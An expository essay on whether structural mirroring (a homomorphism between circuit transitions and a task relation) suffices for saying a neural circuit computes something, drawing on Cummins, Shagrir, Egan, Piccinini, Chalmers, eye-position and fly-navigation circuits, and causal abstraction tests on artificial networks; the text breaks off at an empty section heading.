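# Structural mirroring as a condition for saying that a neural circuit computes a relation

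## What the mirroring condition says

Training adjusts the strengths of a neural network's connections, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough, but this doesn't reveal how the network produces them. Researchers who examine the inside of the network, like neuroscientists who record from a brain, then have to decide what a given part of it computes. Structural mirroring is one possible test. It derives from structural theories of representation, which hold that a map represents a region at least partly because relations on the map preserve relations on the ground. For example, towns that are close together on the ground are close together on the map. Applied to computation, the condition is that a part of a network computes a relation such as addition only if the steps from one internal state to the next preserve that relation among the items the states stand for.

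A dial and a printed card can both be used to add modulo 5. Addition modulo 5 uses the whole numbers from 0 to 4 and starts again from 0 after 4, as a clock starts again after 12, so 3 + 4 = 2. The dial has five notches evenly spaced around its rim. To add 3 and 4, the user sets the pointer to 3 and turns it on by four notches, past 4, 0 and 1, to 2. The card has 25 cells, one for each ordered pair of numbers, and the user finds 2 in the cell where the row for 3 meets the column for 4. Both devices always give the right answer, but do both compute addition?

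Some people will say that the card computes addition, since computing a function may mean no more than giving the right value for every input. Others will feel that only the dial adds, and that the card just records sums someone worked out beforehand. The mirroring condition is meant to make this difference exact, but the obvious formulation fails because the card satisfies it too.

### Circuits, vehicles and interpretations

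An artificial network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from earlier units and passes on a number, its activation. The list of activations across a layer at one moment is an activation vector. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that we can picture such a vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Two states of the layer then have a distance and a direction between them.

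A circuit is a part of the network, including its internal connections, that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, such as answering sums. The task relation is the relation among items that the task is about, in this case that c is the sum of a and b. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what the vehicle means. The vehicle in a network may be a whole activation vector or only a direction in activation space, and in the dial it is the angle of the pointer. An interpretation is a map that assigns to each vehicle the item it stands for, such as the number 3 for an angle of 216 degrees, and the physics of the dial does not determine this assignment.

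To find out which vehicles go with which items, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark, in work that Williams discusses, used linear probes to recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from inside language models. Such a success shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possibilities: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, the format may make it usable, and the system may actually use it. They treat linear decoding as evidence about the format.

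An intervention, in which the experimenter changes an internal state to see what follows, can provide evidence that a system uses that state. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment Williams also reports, trained probes to find latitude and longitude in two language models. They then shifted the activations for a city's name away from the values that matched its true coordinates, and both models became markedly worse at identifying the city's country.

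### The equation

With these terms the condition takes a compact form. Let f be an operation that takes two items to a third. Let g be the transition, the step by which the circuit takes two vehicles to a third. Let I be the interpretation. Then, for every pair of vehicles v1 and v2,

I(g(v1, v2)) = f(I(v1), I(v2)).

On the left side of the equation, the circuit runs and then the interpreter reads the result. On the right, the interpreter reads the two starting states as items and then performs the operation on those items. The equation requires both sides to give the same item. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism.

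For the dial, the items are the numbers 0 to 4 and f is addition modulo 5. The vehicles are the angles 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, g adds two angles and drops any full turn, and I divides the angle by 72. To add 3 and 4, the dial adds 216 and 288 degrees, which makes 504. Dropping a full turn of 360 leaves 144 degrees, and 144 divided by 72 is 2. Adding the numbers directly gives 7, which is also 2 modulo 5. The two results agree for every pair because a full turn contains exactly five steps of 72 degrees, so dropping 360 degrees from the angle is equivalent to subtracting 5 from the number.

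Besides satisfying the equation, the interpretation must map at least one vehicle to every item. Otherwise, an interpretation that assigned 0 to every angle would qualify, because 0 + 0 = 0, and so would the same interpretation of a door hinge. If each item has exactly one vehicle, the map is an isomorphism, or one-to-one match. In a neural network, it is often more realistic to allow several vehicles per item, since many slightly different activation vectors may stand for the same number.

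Even requiring an isomorphism allows more than one reading of the dial. Suppose someone reads 72 degrees as 2, 144 as 4, 216 as 1 and 288 as 3. The dial's step from 216 and 288 to 144 then represents 1 + 3 = 4, which is also true, as are the other 24 sums. Four readings make all 25 sums true, one for each way of multiplying the original labels by 1, 2, 3 or 4.

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave an analysis of this form for ordinary calculators in *Interpretational Semantics* (1989). It explains how a machine can add even though addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any machine. The calculator satisfies a function from button pressings to displays, which are physical events. It thereby instantiates addition, because an interpretation takes the button pressings to a pair of numbers and the display to their sum. Cummins drew this as a picture of London's Tower Bridge, with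 addition as the upper span, the machine's physical function as the lower span, and interpretation as the towers that join them.

On this account, a display represents 5 because of its role in the machine's operations, whatever its shape. If someone had mislabelled the buttons and crossed the display wires, a user could still work out which state stood for which number by looking for a mapping under which the machine adds. Cummins therefore thought it more illuminating to say that the machine represents numbers because it adds than to say the reverse. He also treated the match as a matter of degree, which matters for networks because they may satisfy the equation for most inputs and fail on the rest.

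### Why a correct table passes

The card could be reprinted with arbitrary letters in place of numerals: Q for 0, B for 1, X for 2, M for 3 and D for 4. The vehicles are then the five letters, the transition is the act of looking up a cell, and the interpretation is the key just given. Looking up row M and column D gives X, which stands for 2, and 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. The equation holds for all 25 cells.

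Any one-to-one coding can satisfy the equation. If c gives each item its own code and I decodes it, we can fill the table by the rule g(v1, v2) = c(f(I(v1), I(v2))), which decodes the two codes, performs the operation, and encodes the result. Applying I to both sides cancels c and leaves the equation, I(g(v1, v2)) = f(I(v1), I(v2)). The University of Texas at Austin's *Computation as Simulation* uses the same equation to add the character strings "2" and "3". A program turns the strings into integers, adds them, and turns the result back into the string "5".

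An ordinary computer can also be read in more than one way. Pruss (2020) considers reversing the reading of every 0 and 1 in it, so that in eight digits 11111111 stands for 0 and 11111110 for 1. The voltages do not change. What people normally call binary addition becomes a peculiar operation on inverted numerals, but the sums are still right as long as the conversion to and from decimal follows the new convention.

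Williams traces the worry back at least to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman, who was replying to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that any collection with enough members can bear relations with whatever structure one likes. Saying that some relation among the members has a certain structure therefore says little more than how many members there are.

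A circuit is in a better position than Russell's physical world because its causes determine its transition, so a mathematician cannot choose just any relation over its states. A card with 25 cells and five letters can be filled in 5^25 ways, or about 3 × 10^17, and only 30 of these are addition modulo 5 under some key. Once the states and the transition are given, the equation therefore excludes almost all fillings, but it excludes only those that contain mistakes. A card without mistakes satisfies the equation just as the dial does, and so would a network that had memorised its sums.

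Even this much depends on fixing the states beforehand. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them), provided that someone groups the physical states suitably. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer that a correct description of a real mechanism must fit not only the sequence of states it ran through but also how it would have responded to inputs and disturbances that never occurred. For example, the dial would have stopped at 0 if the second number had been 2. This requirement rules out a rock that someone relabels as a calculator after the event, but it doesn't rule out the card, which would also have given 0.

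Cummins ran into a related difficulty. If any one-to-one mapping counted as an interpretation, an adding machine would also multiply, since an interpreter could pair each sum with the corresponding product. But the machine displays 4 for both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, while 2 × 2 is 4 and 1 × 3 is 3, so the interpreter would have to ignore the display and do the multiplication himself. Requiring the mapping to preserve structure rules out this example but not others. For example, x + y has the same structure as 2π(x + y), but nobody thinks a cheap adding machine computes 2π(x + y).

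He proposed allowing only "direct" interpretations, under which "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function", but acknowledged that he could not define directness. An interpreter can hide the forbidden calculation in a huge lookup table and read the display by consulting it, while some legitimate interpretations, such as reading a base-3 display, take real effort. Requiring directness does not help with the card, because the key from letters to numbers is as simple as the dial's division by 72, and the card does all the work of producing the answer.

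### Three strengths of mirroring

A defender must therefore ask for more than the equation. The three demands below have no settled names in the literature.

Input-output mirroring is the weakest form of the condition. It requires the circuit's overall map from inputs to outputs to match the task relation under an interpretation, but places no constraint on the steps in between. The card meets this requirement, as does every device that is always right, so anyone who requires only input-output mirroring has to grant that the card computes addition.

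Step-by-step mirroring also requires each intermediate transition to match an operation on the items represented. When the dial adds 4 to 3, its pointer moves from 216 degrees to 288, then to 0, 72 and 144. Under the interpretation, these positions stand for 3, 4, 0, 1 and 2, so each notch adds 1. If the dial is stopped partway, its position stands for a correct partial sum. Cummins's account of computing a function, as opposed to merely satisfying it, is similar. A mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing it. On his account, a system computes a function when it executes a program whose individual steps it merely satisfies, and an interpretation of the whole must interpret those steps. Causal abstraction, a more recent related idea, links a detailed system to a simpler causal model by requiring matched interventions to have matched effects.

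If looking up a cell counts as one transition, the card passes because it has no intermediate steps to check. Requiring intermediate states with interpretations of their own would not exclude it, since a user who finds the row first and the column second has such a state. "Row M selected" can stand for 3, and the final retrieval again takes 3 and 4 to 2. The card lacks a procedure that its answers share. The same notch mechanism serves every sum on the dial, while the cell for 3 and 4 contributes to no other sum. Step-by-step mirroring excludes the card only if it also requires transitions that work across many inputs, and much of the exclusion is then due to that requirement.

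Geometric mirroring concerns relations among the vehicles themselves, such as distance or angle. On the dial, consecutive numbers sit at neighbouring angles, and the turn from 1 to 3 equals the turn from 2 to 4. The letters Q, B, X, M and D have no such arrangement, but the card could use the angles 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 as codes instead. The codes would then have exactly the geometry of the dial, and the user would still look up every answer. Geometric mirroring is therefore not simply a further degree of step-by-step mirroring, since a device can have the right geometry without using it, and another device might step correctly through states whose distances from one another follow no pattern.

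### The use condition

The card with angles for codes shows why most defenders of structural theories add a use condition, which requires the system's success to depend on the correspondence. It is not enough that an observer can find one. Williams argues for this condition in the case of language models. He thinks correspondences are so common that a theory relying on them alone would make every structure a representation of countless things. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he divides the use condition into two parts.

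The first part, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relation among the vehicles. Neurons may differ in colour, and the order of their hues may happen to match some order in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to differences of hue. The second part, success relevance, requires that how well the system does depends on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might even be sensitive to those neural distances, but the asteroids would have no part in explaining how the frog catches flies.

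We can apply this to the two devices by swapping the angles assigned to 3 and 4. On the dial, 3 then sits at 288 degrees and 4 at 216. The dial still adds angles as before, so 1 + 2 ends at 216 degrees, which is now labelled 4, and 13 of the 25 sums come out wrong. On the card that has angles for codes, we make the same swap in the rows, columns, cells and key, and every answer remains right. The dial's success therefore depends on the geometry of its vehicles, unlike the card's. The card meets the use condition in another respect, because its success depends on the match between its cells and the sums, and overwriting a cell makes one answer wrong. So the use condition does not exclude tables, but it does show which correspondence a device relies on.

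Evidence from networks is rarely so clear. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models answer questions about capital cities. They found that at certain layers the model adds a particular vector to its current state, which moves the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to the state for China, the result was "Beijing". One operation on vehicles thus corresponded to one relation among items across many cases, which is the sort of shared procedure that the card lacks. In 37 per cent of cases, however, the intervention had no effect. Williams takes the result as a hint of causal sensitivity to relations between vectors, but adds that it leaves open which correspondence explains the success. The model might rely on the relation between countries and their capitals, or on how often names occur together in text, where Australia may appear with Sydney more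 often than with Canberra. To decide between these, experimenters would have to tighten each correspondence separately and compare the effects on performance.

Such a comparison also requires a standard of success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would be the wrong capital but still a correct prediction of what people write. Williams uses the training history to decide which standard applies. The standard is easier to identify for arithmetic, because a network that learned from sums was corrected against the sums themselves.

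Cummins doubted that use adds anything. He argued that a system uses a simulation of one function when that function's values feed into another, which only creates a larger computation to interpret. Any alternative reading with the same structure will carry over to the larger computation. Appealing to evolution or the surroundings would not help, he argued, because they act on the physical structure, which is the same under all these readings. He is right about the four readings of the dial, since no experiment on its inner workings could show that 72 degrees stands for 1 and not for 2. But his argument does not affect the use condition's other purpose, which is to establish whether the transition depends on the angles at all. Exchanging the marks tests this, and the result is a fact about the mechanism under all four readings.

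### From what a state represents to what a circuit computes

The condition comes from theories of representation. Chris Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argued that many kinds of representation depend on a structure shared by the representation and what it represents, which lets people draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about its representation. O'Brien and Opie, Ramsey, Shea and others developed versions of the idea for minds and brains, and Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some form of it. A common example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and cells for adjacent spots excite each other strongly. On several models, the rat plans a route while standing still by activating cells in sequence along these connections.

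What a circuit computes is a different question from what its states represent. William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation in classical computational theories*, describes an adding device's task much as Cummins does, as turning numerals into numerals for their sums, and observes that the states in between need not represent anything for the device to instantiate addition. Conversely, a circuit might contain a state that represents 3 by any reasonable standard and only pass it on unchanged.

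The mirroring condition links representation to computation through its choice of relation. In the usual examples, the relation among the vehicles is one like distance or strength of connection. Another relation among vehicles is "the circuit produces v3 from v1 and v2", and a relation among items is "c is the sum of a and b". If the first must correspond to the second, the circuit's transition must take states that represent the addends to a state that represents their sum. Concluding that the circuit computes addition also requires the premise that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. Shagrir defends a semantic view of this kind in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. Philosophers who identify a computation by the causal roles of its states, without regard to meaning, reject that premise.

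The "only if" claim needs another premise. Williams notes that structural theories come in stronger and weaker versions. On the strong version, only structural correspondence can ground representation, while weaker versions allow other grounds, such as correlation. Suppose that the letter M on the card stands for 3 because it reliably goes with 3, or because the printer stipulated it. Then the card has vehicles for addends and sums, and looking up a cell takes the addends to their sum. Someone who holds a weaker version has no reason so far to deny that the card adds. The strong version would not exclude the card by itself either, since the lookups already satisfy the bare equation. To exclude it, a defender of "only if" needs a separate argument that "computes" implies a shared procedure, or a geometry that the procedure exploits.

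Ramsey held that classical theories of cognition, which explain thought as the manipulation of symbols, rely on structural representation, but that newer accounts, such as neural network models, do not. Shagrir disagreed. He closely studied computational work on the oculomotor system, which moves the eyes, and argued that the newer accounts rely on structural representation too.

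## Brain circuits for eye position and heading

When the head turns, a reflex moves the eyes at the same speed in the opposite direction, so the image on the retina stays still. The semicircular canals behind the ears signal the head's velocity, but the eye muscles also need a signal for what position to hold. A brainstem network called the neural integrator produces this position signal from velocity signals. Shagrir uses it as the main example in his account of what it is for a physical system to compute.

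### Turning velocity into position

Integrating velocity gives position by adding up the distance covered from moment to moment. An eye that starts at the centre and turns at 10 degrees a second for half a second ends up 10 × 0.5 = 5 degrees from the centre.

Suppose that the circuit's input cells fire 2 extra spikes a second for every degree per second of eye velocity, and its output cells fire 4 extra spikes a second for every degree of eye position. For the movement above, the input rises by 20 spikes a second for half a second, and integrating this gives 10. If the circuit multiplies by a fixed gain of 2, its output rises by 20 spikes a second, which represents 5 degrees. The input represents a velocity of 10 degrees per second, and integrating that over half a second also gives 5 degrees, so the equation for mirroring holds. The output is related to the input by integration, just as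 the eye's position is related to its velocity.

David Robinson inferred in 1968 that such a circuit must exist. He had evidence that cells on the input side fire in proportion to head velocity, while cells that drive an eye muscle fire in proportion to eye position. Shagrir points out that the inference needs a further premise, that the function from input to output mirrors the relation between velocity and position. If the cells do encode velocity and position in this way, the premise follows almost automatically, because the two signals will be related as velocity and position are. But the recordings don't show whether the circuit produces the position signal from the velocity signal. The position signal could in principle come from sensors in the eye muscles.

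The circuit also seems to store the position. People can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for up to dozens of seconds, usually with a drift of less than one degree per second. When this memory is damaged, the eyes keep drifting back to a resting point. Sebastian Seung and others explain the memory by feedback among the cells. In a version with a single variable, let x be the network's activity, u the velocity signal, w the strength of the feedback and τ the time over which activity would fade without it:

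τ dx/dt = −x + wx + u.

When w is exactly 1, the first two terms cancel, so the activity changes only while a velocity signal arrives, and x accumulates u. If w is 0.99 and τ is a tenth of a second, the stored position fades over about 10 seconds. In the full network, one pattern of activity has feedback of exactly 1 and all the others have less, so the network's steady states form a line. Each point on the line stands for an eye position, and the distance between two points corresponds to the distance between the positions they stand for. In this model the integrator has geometric mirroring too, though real cells are unlikely to be tuned so exactly.

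### Shagrir's modelling view

On Shagrir's account, a physical system computes when it meets three conditions. First, its input-output function must mirror a relation in some target domain, such as the relation between the eye's velocity and its position. Second, the system must implement a formal structure whose input-output function is the mathematical function that the system and the target share, in this case integration. Third, its inputs and outputs must represent the related items in the target. These items can be physical, like the eye velocities and positions that the integrator represents, or abstract, like the numbers that Cummins's calculator represents.

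Shagrir's mirroring condition applies only to the input-output function. The steps between input and output may follow an algorithm that corresponds to nothing in the eye, and the account does not require the line of resting states. It therefore does not support the claim that a circuit computes a relation only if every internal transition preserves it.

He requires some mirroring mainly because it explains why a computation suits its task. A description of the wiring can explain how the circuit integrates, but not why integrating puts the eye in the right place when exponentiating would not. If eye position depended on velocity in some other way, the same circuit would no longer produce signals for eye position.

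Shagrir requires only input-output mirroring, but he does not think that an addition table computes. He imagines a table in which a mechanism connects the squares labelled 3 and 4 to a square labelled 7. He says that this may mirror addition but does not implement it. Addition is symmetric, but the table uses different squares for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, and someone could relabel the 7 for 4 + 3 as 8 without changing the mechanism.

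This argument depends on the table having two separate output squares for one sum. The lettered card described earlier has the letter X in both cells, so reading X as a different number changes both answers. If the vehicle for the answer is the letter, the card respects the symmetry of addition and seems to implement it. The same would be true of a neural network with one output unit for each possible answer. Shagrir's conditions therefore exclude some tables and allow others because of how they encode their answers.

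### One gate, two functions

So far the vehicles have been taken as given, but Shagrir argues that what a system represents helps determine which physical states count as the same vehicle. His example is an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, which emits a high voltage (7 to 10 volts) if both inputs are high, a low voltage (0 to 3 volts) if both are low, and a medium voltage (4 to 6 volts) otherwise. To treat it as a logic gate, someone must group the three levels into 0 and 1.

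| Inputs, in either order | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate is an AND-gate under the first grouping, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR-gate under the second, giving 1 when at least one input is 1. Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation. His claim is much weaker than Putnam's, because both readings use the same voltages, group neighbouring levels together and are consistent with what the gate would do with other inputs.

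The ambiguity also affects addition. A device can add two binary digits using an AND-gate for the carried digit and an XOR-gate for the other digit. An XOR-gate gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Shagrir describes a second three-level gate that is XOR under the first grouping and OR under the second. When both inputs are high, the first gate emits high and the second emits medium. If only high counts as 1, the output is 10, binary for 2, and the device has added 1 and 1. If medium also counts as 1, the output is 11, and the device consists of two OR-gates and does not add.

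On this argument, when we classify a system by what it computes, we may count only one of the structures it implements, and a different one when it does a different task. The voltages are the same under both readings, so something else must determine which structure counts. Shagrir says it is the content of the states. If low and medium both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the gate computes AND. If medium stands for oranges instead, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would change nothing, because the grouping depends only on which states have the same content.

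### Egan, Piccinini and Chalmers

Frances Egan accepts that the eye circuit computes integration but denies that eyes are part of the computational theory. On her view, the theory specifies a mathematical function and the physical states that carry its inputs and outputs. Describing those states as representing eye velocities and positions adds a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability psychologists want to explain. She argues that computational theories should generalise across environments. An integrator moved from the eye to some other system would still integrate, and a theory that classified it by what it represents would leave out what the two uses have in common.

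Shagrir agrees that changing what a circuit represents often leaves its computation unchanged. But he objects that Egan's theory doesn't explain why integration, rather than some other function, produces signals for eye position. Egan can answer that this is a good question but not one about what the circuit computes, so their dispute is partly about what a computational theory has to explain.

The ambiguous gates are harder for Egan to handle. She dismisses deviant interpretations because they explain nothing, but Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes a gate for which both interpretations explain something. The gate takes inputs from the left and right sides of an arm's gripping surface. In one set-up, high voltages stand for pressure and the output is high when there is pressure on either side, so the gate computes OR. In the other, low voltages stand for pressure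 and the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, so the same gate computes AND. If the specific content determines which function the gate computes, it is more than a gloss on a computation that was already settled.

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that facts outside the device settle which function it computes, but he thinks they need not be facts about representation. It may be enough to know which external events cause the inputs and how the outputs affect things such as muscle fibres. If the gate's high output voltages move an arm and the others do not, for example, the gate computes AND. This view is attractive because it explains the choice of function without first requiring a theory of how brain states get their meaning.

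Shagrir replies that the arm's movement can be ambiguous too. If medium voltages cause a medium movement, whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on whether a medium movement counts as movement. He also describes a gate whose medium and high outputs both stand for oranges, although only high outputs move the arm. Judged by the movement, the gate computes AND, but an explanation of how the system sorts apples from oranges would cite OR. Shagrir calls this second argument tentative, and he allows that some wider description of the surroundings might remove the ambiguity without mentioning content.

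Piccinini's argument is stronger for the eye circuit than for the gate. The circuit's output turns the eye by a graded amount, and the position it is supposed to represent is the position it turns the eye to. The causal and semantic descriptions therefore pick out the same function. Shagrir would say that the causal facts here explain what the content consists in, which is compatible with his own view.

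David Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, as Miłkowski (2011) explains in *Beyond Formal Structure*. He requires neither content nor a biological purpose. This is also a mirroring condition, but it relates the mechanism to an abstract automaton rather than to represented items. On this view, the eye circuit's organisation would make it an integrator even if there were no eye. The view's main advantage is that it makes implementation objective, because causal structure includes how the system would have responded to other inputs. Ma and Kanai use the same point to answer Putnam.

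Shagrir can accept most of this as an account of implementation. He objects that the three-level gate meets Chalmers's requirements for both AND and OR, so its causal organisation does not determine which one it computes. A defender could say that the gate really computes the full three-level function, from which both others follow. But then two sensors that do the same job by the same two-valued function would compute different things if one of them happened to have a third level, and perhaps no two physical devices would ever compute the same thing. The defender could also say that the gate computes both functions and that we cite whichever explains the task at hand. Shagrir thinks this concedes his point, because something beyond the full causal structure then selects the function. He still needs his replies to Piccinini to show that this extra factor is content.

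Miłkowski raises a different difficulty, which matters for a circuit with graded signals. Chalmers describes computations as automata whose states are lists of separate values, and says that a digital machine can simulate continuous systems as precisely as one likes. Miłkowski objects that a digital simulation has a different causal structure from the continuous process it simulates, and causal structure is what matters in Chalmers's account.

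### A fly circuit that adds vectors

A fly does not always travel in the direction it faces, since wind can push it sideways. If it faces 30 degrees clockwise from a landmark and moves directly to its right, its direction of travel is 30 + 90 = 120 degrees clockwise from the landmark. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) describes a circuit in the fruit fly's brain that computes this direction by adding vectors, which are quantities with a length and an angle.

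The circuit represents each vector by a wave of activity across a row of cells. Every cell has its own angle x, and for a vector of length A and angle a its activity rises and falls as A cos(x − a). The position of the peak gives the vector's angle and the height of the wave gives its length. The same expression can be written as

A cos(x − a) = (A cos a) cos x + (A sin a) sin x,

where the two bracketed numbers are the vector's coordinates. Adding two waves cell by cell therefore adds the coordinates, which is how vectors add. For example, a wave of height 3 with its peak at 0 degrees and one of height 4 with its peak at 90 degrees sum to a wave of height 5 with its peak at about 53 degrees.

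To find the direction of travel, the circuit starts with a bump of activity that follows the fly's heading. Four groups of cells receive copies of this bump, and their connections to the next region shift the copies so that they peak 45 and 135 degrees to either side of the heading. Each copy grows taller the more the fly moves in that copy's direction. When a fly facing 30 degrees moves to its right, the copies at 75 and 165 degrees are tall and the two on the left are short, so the sum peaks at 120 degrees. The rear-facing copies are needed because the two front copies could only represent directions between them. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes how a shift of half the row, which rotates a vector by 180 degrees, extends the range to the full circle.

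This is input-output mirroring, since the circuit turns signals for heading and for movement relative to the body into a signal for direction of travel. It is also geometric mirroring, because the relations among the waves match the relations among the vectors. With eight evenly spaced cells and ideal waves, two patterns of activity are exactly twice as far apart in activation space as the vectors they stand for. The integrator's states also have a geometry, but they lie on a line, and the model was designed partly to explain how the eye keeps still. In the fly, the researchers could measure the separate waves and test whether their sum behaved as the geometry predicts.

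Lyu and colleagues fixed flies in place inside a cylinder of lights. A bright dot turned as the fly steered, like a distant landmark, and a field of moving dots simulated travel in six directions. While the flies beat their wings, the researchers imaged the heading bump and a second bump in the cells where the four waves meet. The angle between the two bumps matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the body. The researchers then shifted four waves of the measured heights by 45 and 135 degrees and added them. The peak of this sum agreed closely with the measured position of the second bump, without any parameter adjusted to fit it. This calculation assumed that all four groups of cells contribute equally, but weighting the groups by their numbers of synapses also gave good agreement.

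Interventions support the same account. When the researchers blocked the output of the heading cells in walking flies, the travel bump persisted but no longer followed the landmark. Silencing the cells that carry the rear-facing waves brought the travel bump closer to the heading bump. Exciting those cells, or inhibiting the ones that carry the front-facing waves, moved it to about 180 degrees from the heading. One would expect these changes from shortening or lengthening the corresponding vectors. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the researchers read the travel direction from a neighbouring cell type that gets most of its input from the cells of interest. They also produced the excitation and inhibition through other neurons that they took to be inhibitory.

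In a parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, Lu, Behbahani and Hamburg (2022) located the same conversion in the same region. The evidence is better for direction than for speed. A signal for the whole travel vector should grow with speed whichever way the fly is going, but Lyu and colleagues found that the signal did so mainly when the simulated travel was forwards. The interventions show that the summed signal responds to the heights of the waves, which is the causal sensitivity that the use condition requires. The experiments on tethered flies did not test whether a fly finds its way better when the match is closer.

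## A network that judges whether two pairs match

Lyu and colleagues could silence or excite whole groups of cells in a fly. In an artificial network, researchers can read and overwrite any activation, so they can test claims about its internal steps much more directly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what such tests must show before we can say that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

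The main example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain two objects of the same kind or both are mixed. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces. A diamond with a circle matches a smiling face with a frowning one, since both pairs are mixed. A pair of diamonds does not match a smiling face with a frowning one. Psychologists use this hierarchical equality task to test abstract thought because it is about a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success.

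Some researchers argued that the task requires a system that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks could not generalise on it in the right way. Geiger and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary trained networks can do so if each object enters the network as a pattern across many units. But their result doesn't show whether such a network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

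### Three gates and a swap

The algorithm that psychologists have in mind needs only three gates. Let A1 and A2 stand for the first two objects and A3 and A4 for the second two, each with the value 0 or 1. For example, A3 might be 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one. An XNOR-gate gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Then

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), C = XNOR(B1, B2).

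B1 is 1 if the first pair is the same, B2 is 1 if the second pair is the same, and C is 1 if the pairs match.

Geiger and colleagues treat this as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a rule with a constant. If someone holds B2 at 1, for instance, A3 and A4 no longer have any effect, and C equals B1.

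Researchers compare the model with a network using interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had for a different input. Suppose the first pair in the base input is the same and the second is mixed, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. In the source input, the first pair is mixed and the second is the same, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C is again 0. If we run the model on the base input but set B1 to its source value of 0, both comparisons are 0 and C becomes 1. The model then outputs "match", although it outputs "no match" for either input alone.

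The researchers then do the same to the network. They choose some units as the candidate vehicle for B1, run the network on the source input, and record those units' activations. They run it again on the base input, overwrite the units with the recorded values, and let the later layers run. If the network now outputs "match", it agrees with the model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of agreements over many pairs of source and base inputs.

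Causal abstraction is the relation that these swaps test. Suppose that τ translates states of the network into states of the model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. For every intervention i that ω covers, the definition requires

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the model under ω(i).

Translating before the run must give the same result as translating after it, as in the equation for mirroring. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory behind this requirement.

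*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable of the model is represented. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, assigns every variable in the model its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none of them. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that fits the three gates in this way. If x1 and x2 are the first two inputs, one unit in the first hidden layer holds x1 − x2 and a second holds x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by 0 in both. When the inputs are equal, both units are 0, and when they differ, one is positive. Checking whether the two units are equal therefore gives the value of B1. Two more units do the same for the second pair. The next layer helps to combine the results and corresponds to nothing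 in the model.

### Rotating the activation space

Training rarely produces anything so tidy, because it tends to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. Suppose b1 is 1 if the first pair is the same and −1 if it is mixed, and b2 is defined the same way for the second pair. Suppose also that one unit has the activation b1 + b2 and another has b1 − b2. The base input above then gives the activations (0, 2), and the source input gives (0, −2). Copying only the first unit from source to base changes nothing, and copying only the second reproduces the whole source state. The network would answer "no match" both times, so an experimenter who looked for B1 in single units would conclude that it was not there.

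But if we rotate the axes of the activation space by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates depends only on b1 and the other only on b2. Swapping the first new coordinate gives b1 = −1 and b2 = −1, or (−2, 0) in the original activations. Both pairs now count as mixed, and the network should answer "match".

Something like this happened with the real network. Geiger and another group of colleagues reported in 2024 that they could not find separate groups of units for B1 and B2, but that the network matched the three gates after they rotated the space of a hidden layer's activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swapping the new coordinates changes the network's answers as the model predicts, then checks the result on swaps not used in training.

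A rotation is an example of what Geiger and colleagues call a translation, a reversible redescription of the network's state in new variables. A model is an abstraction under translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that system. They propose the principle of "No Computation without Abstraction", that a system implements a computational model only if the model is an abstraction under translation of the system. This condition is only a necessary one, and it allows any reversible translation, however complicated.

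### A circuit with an idle comparison

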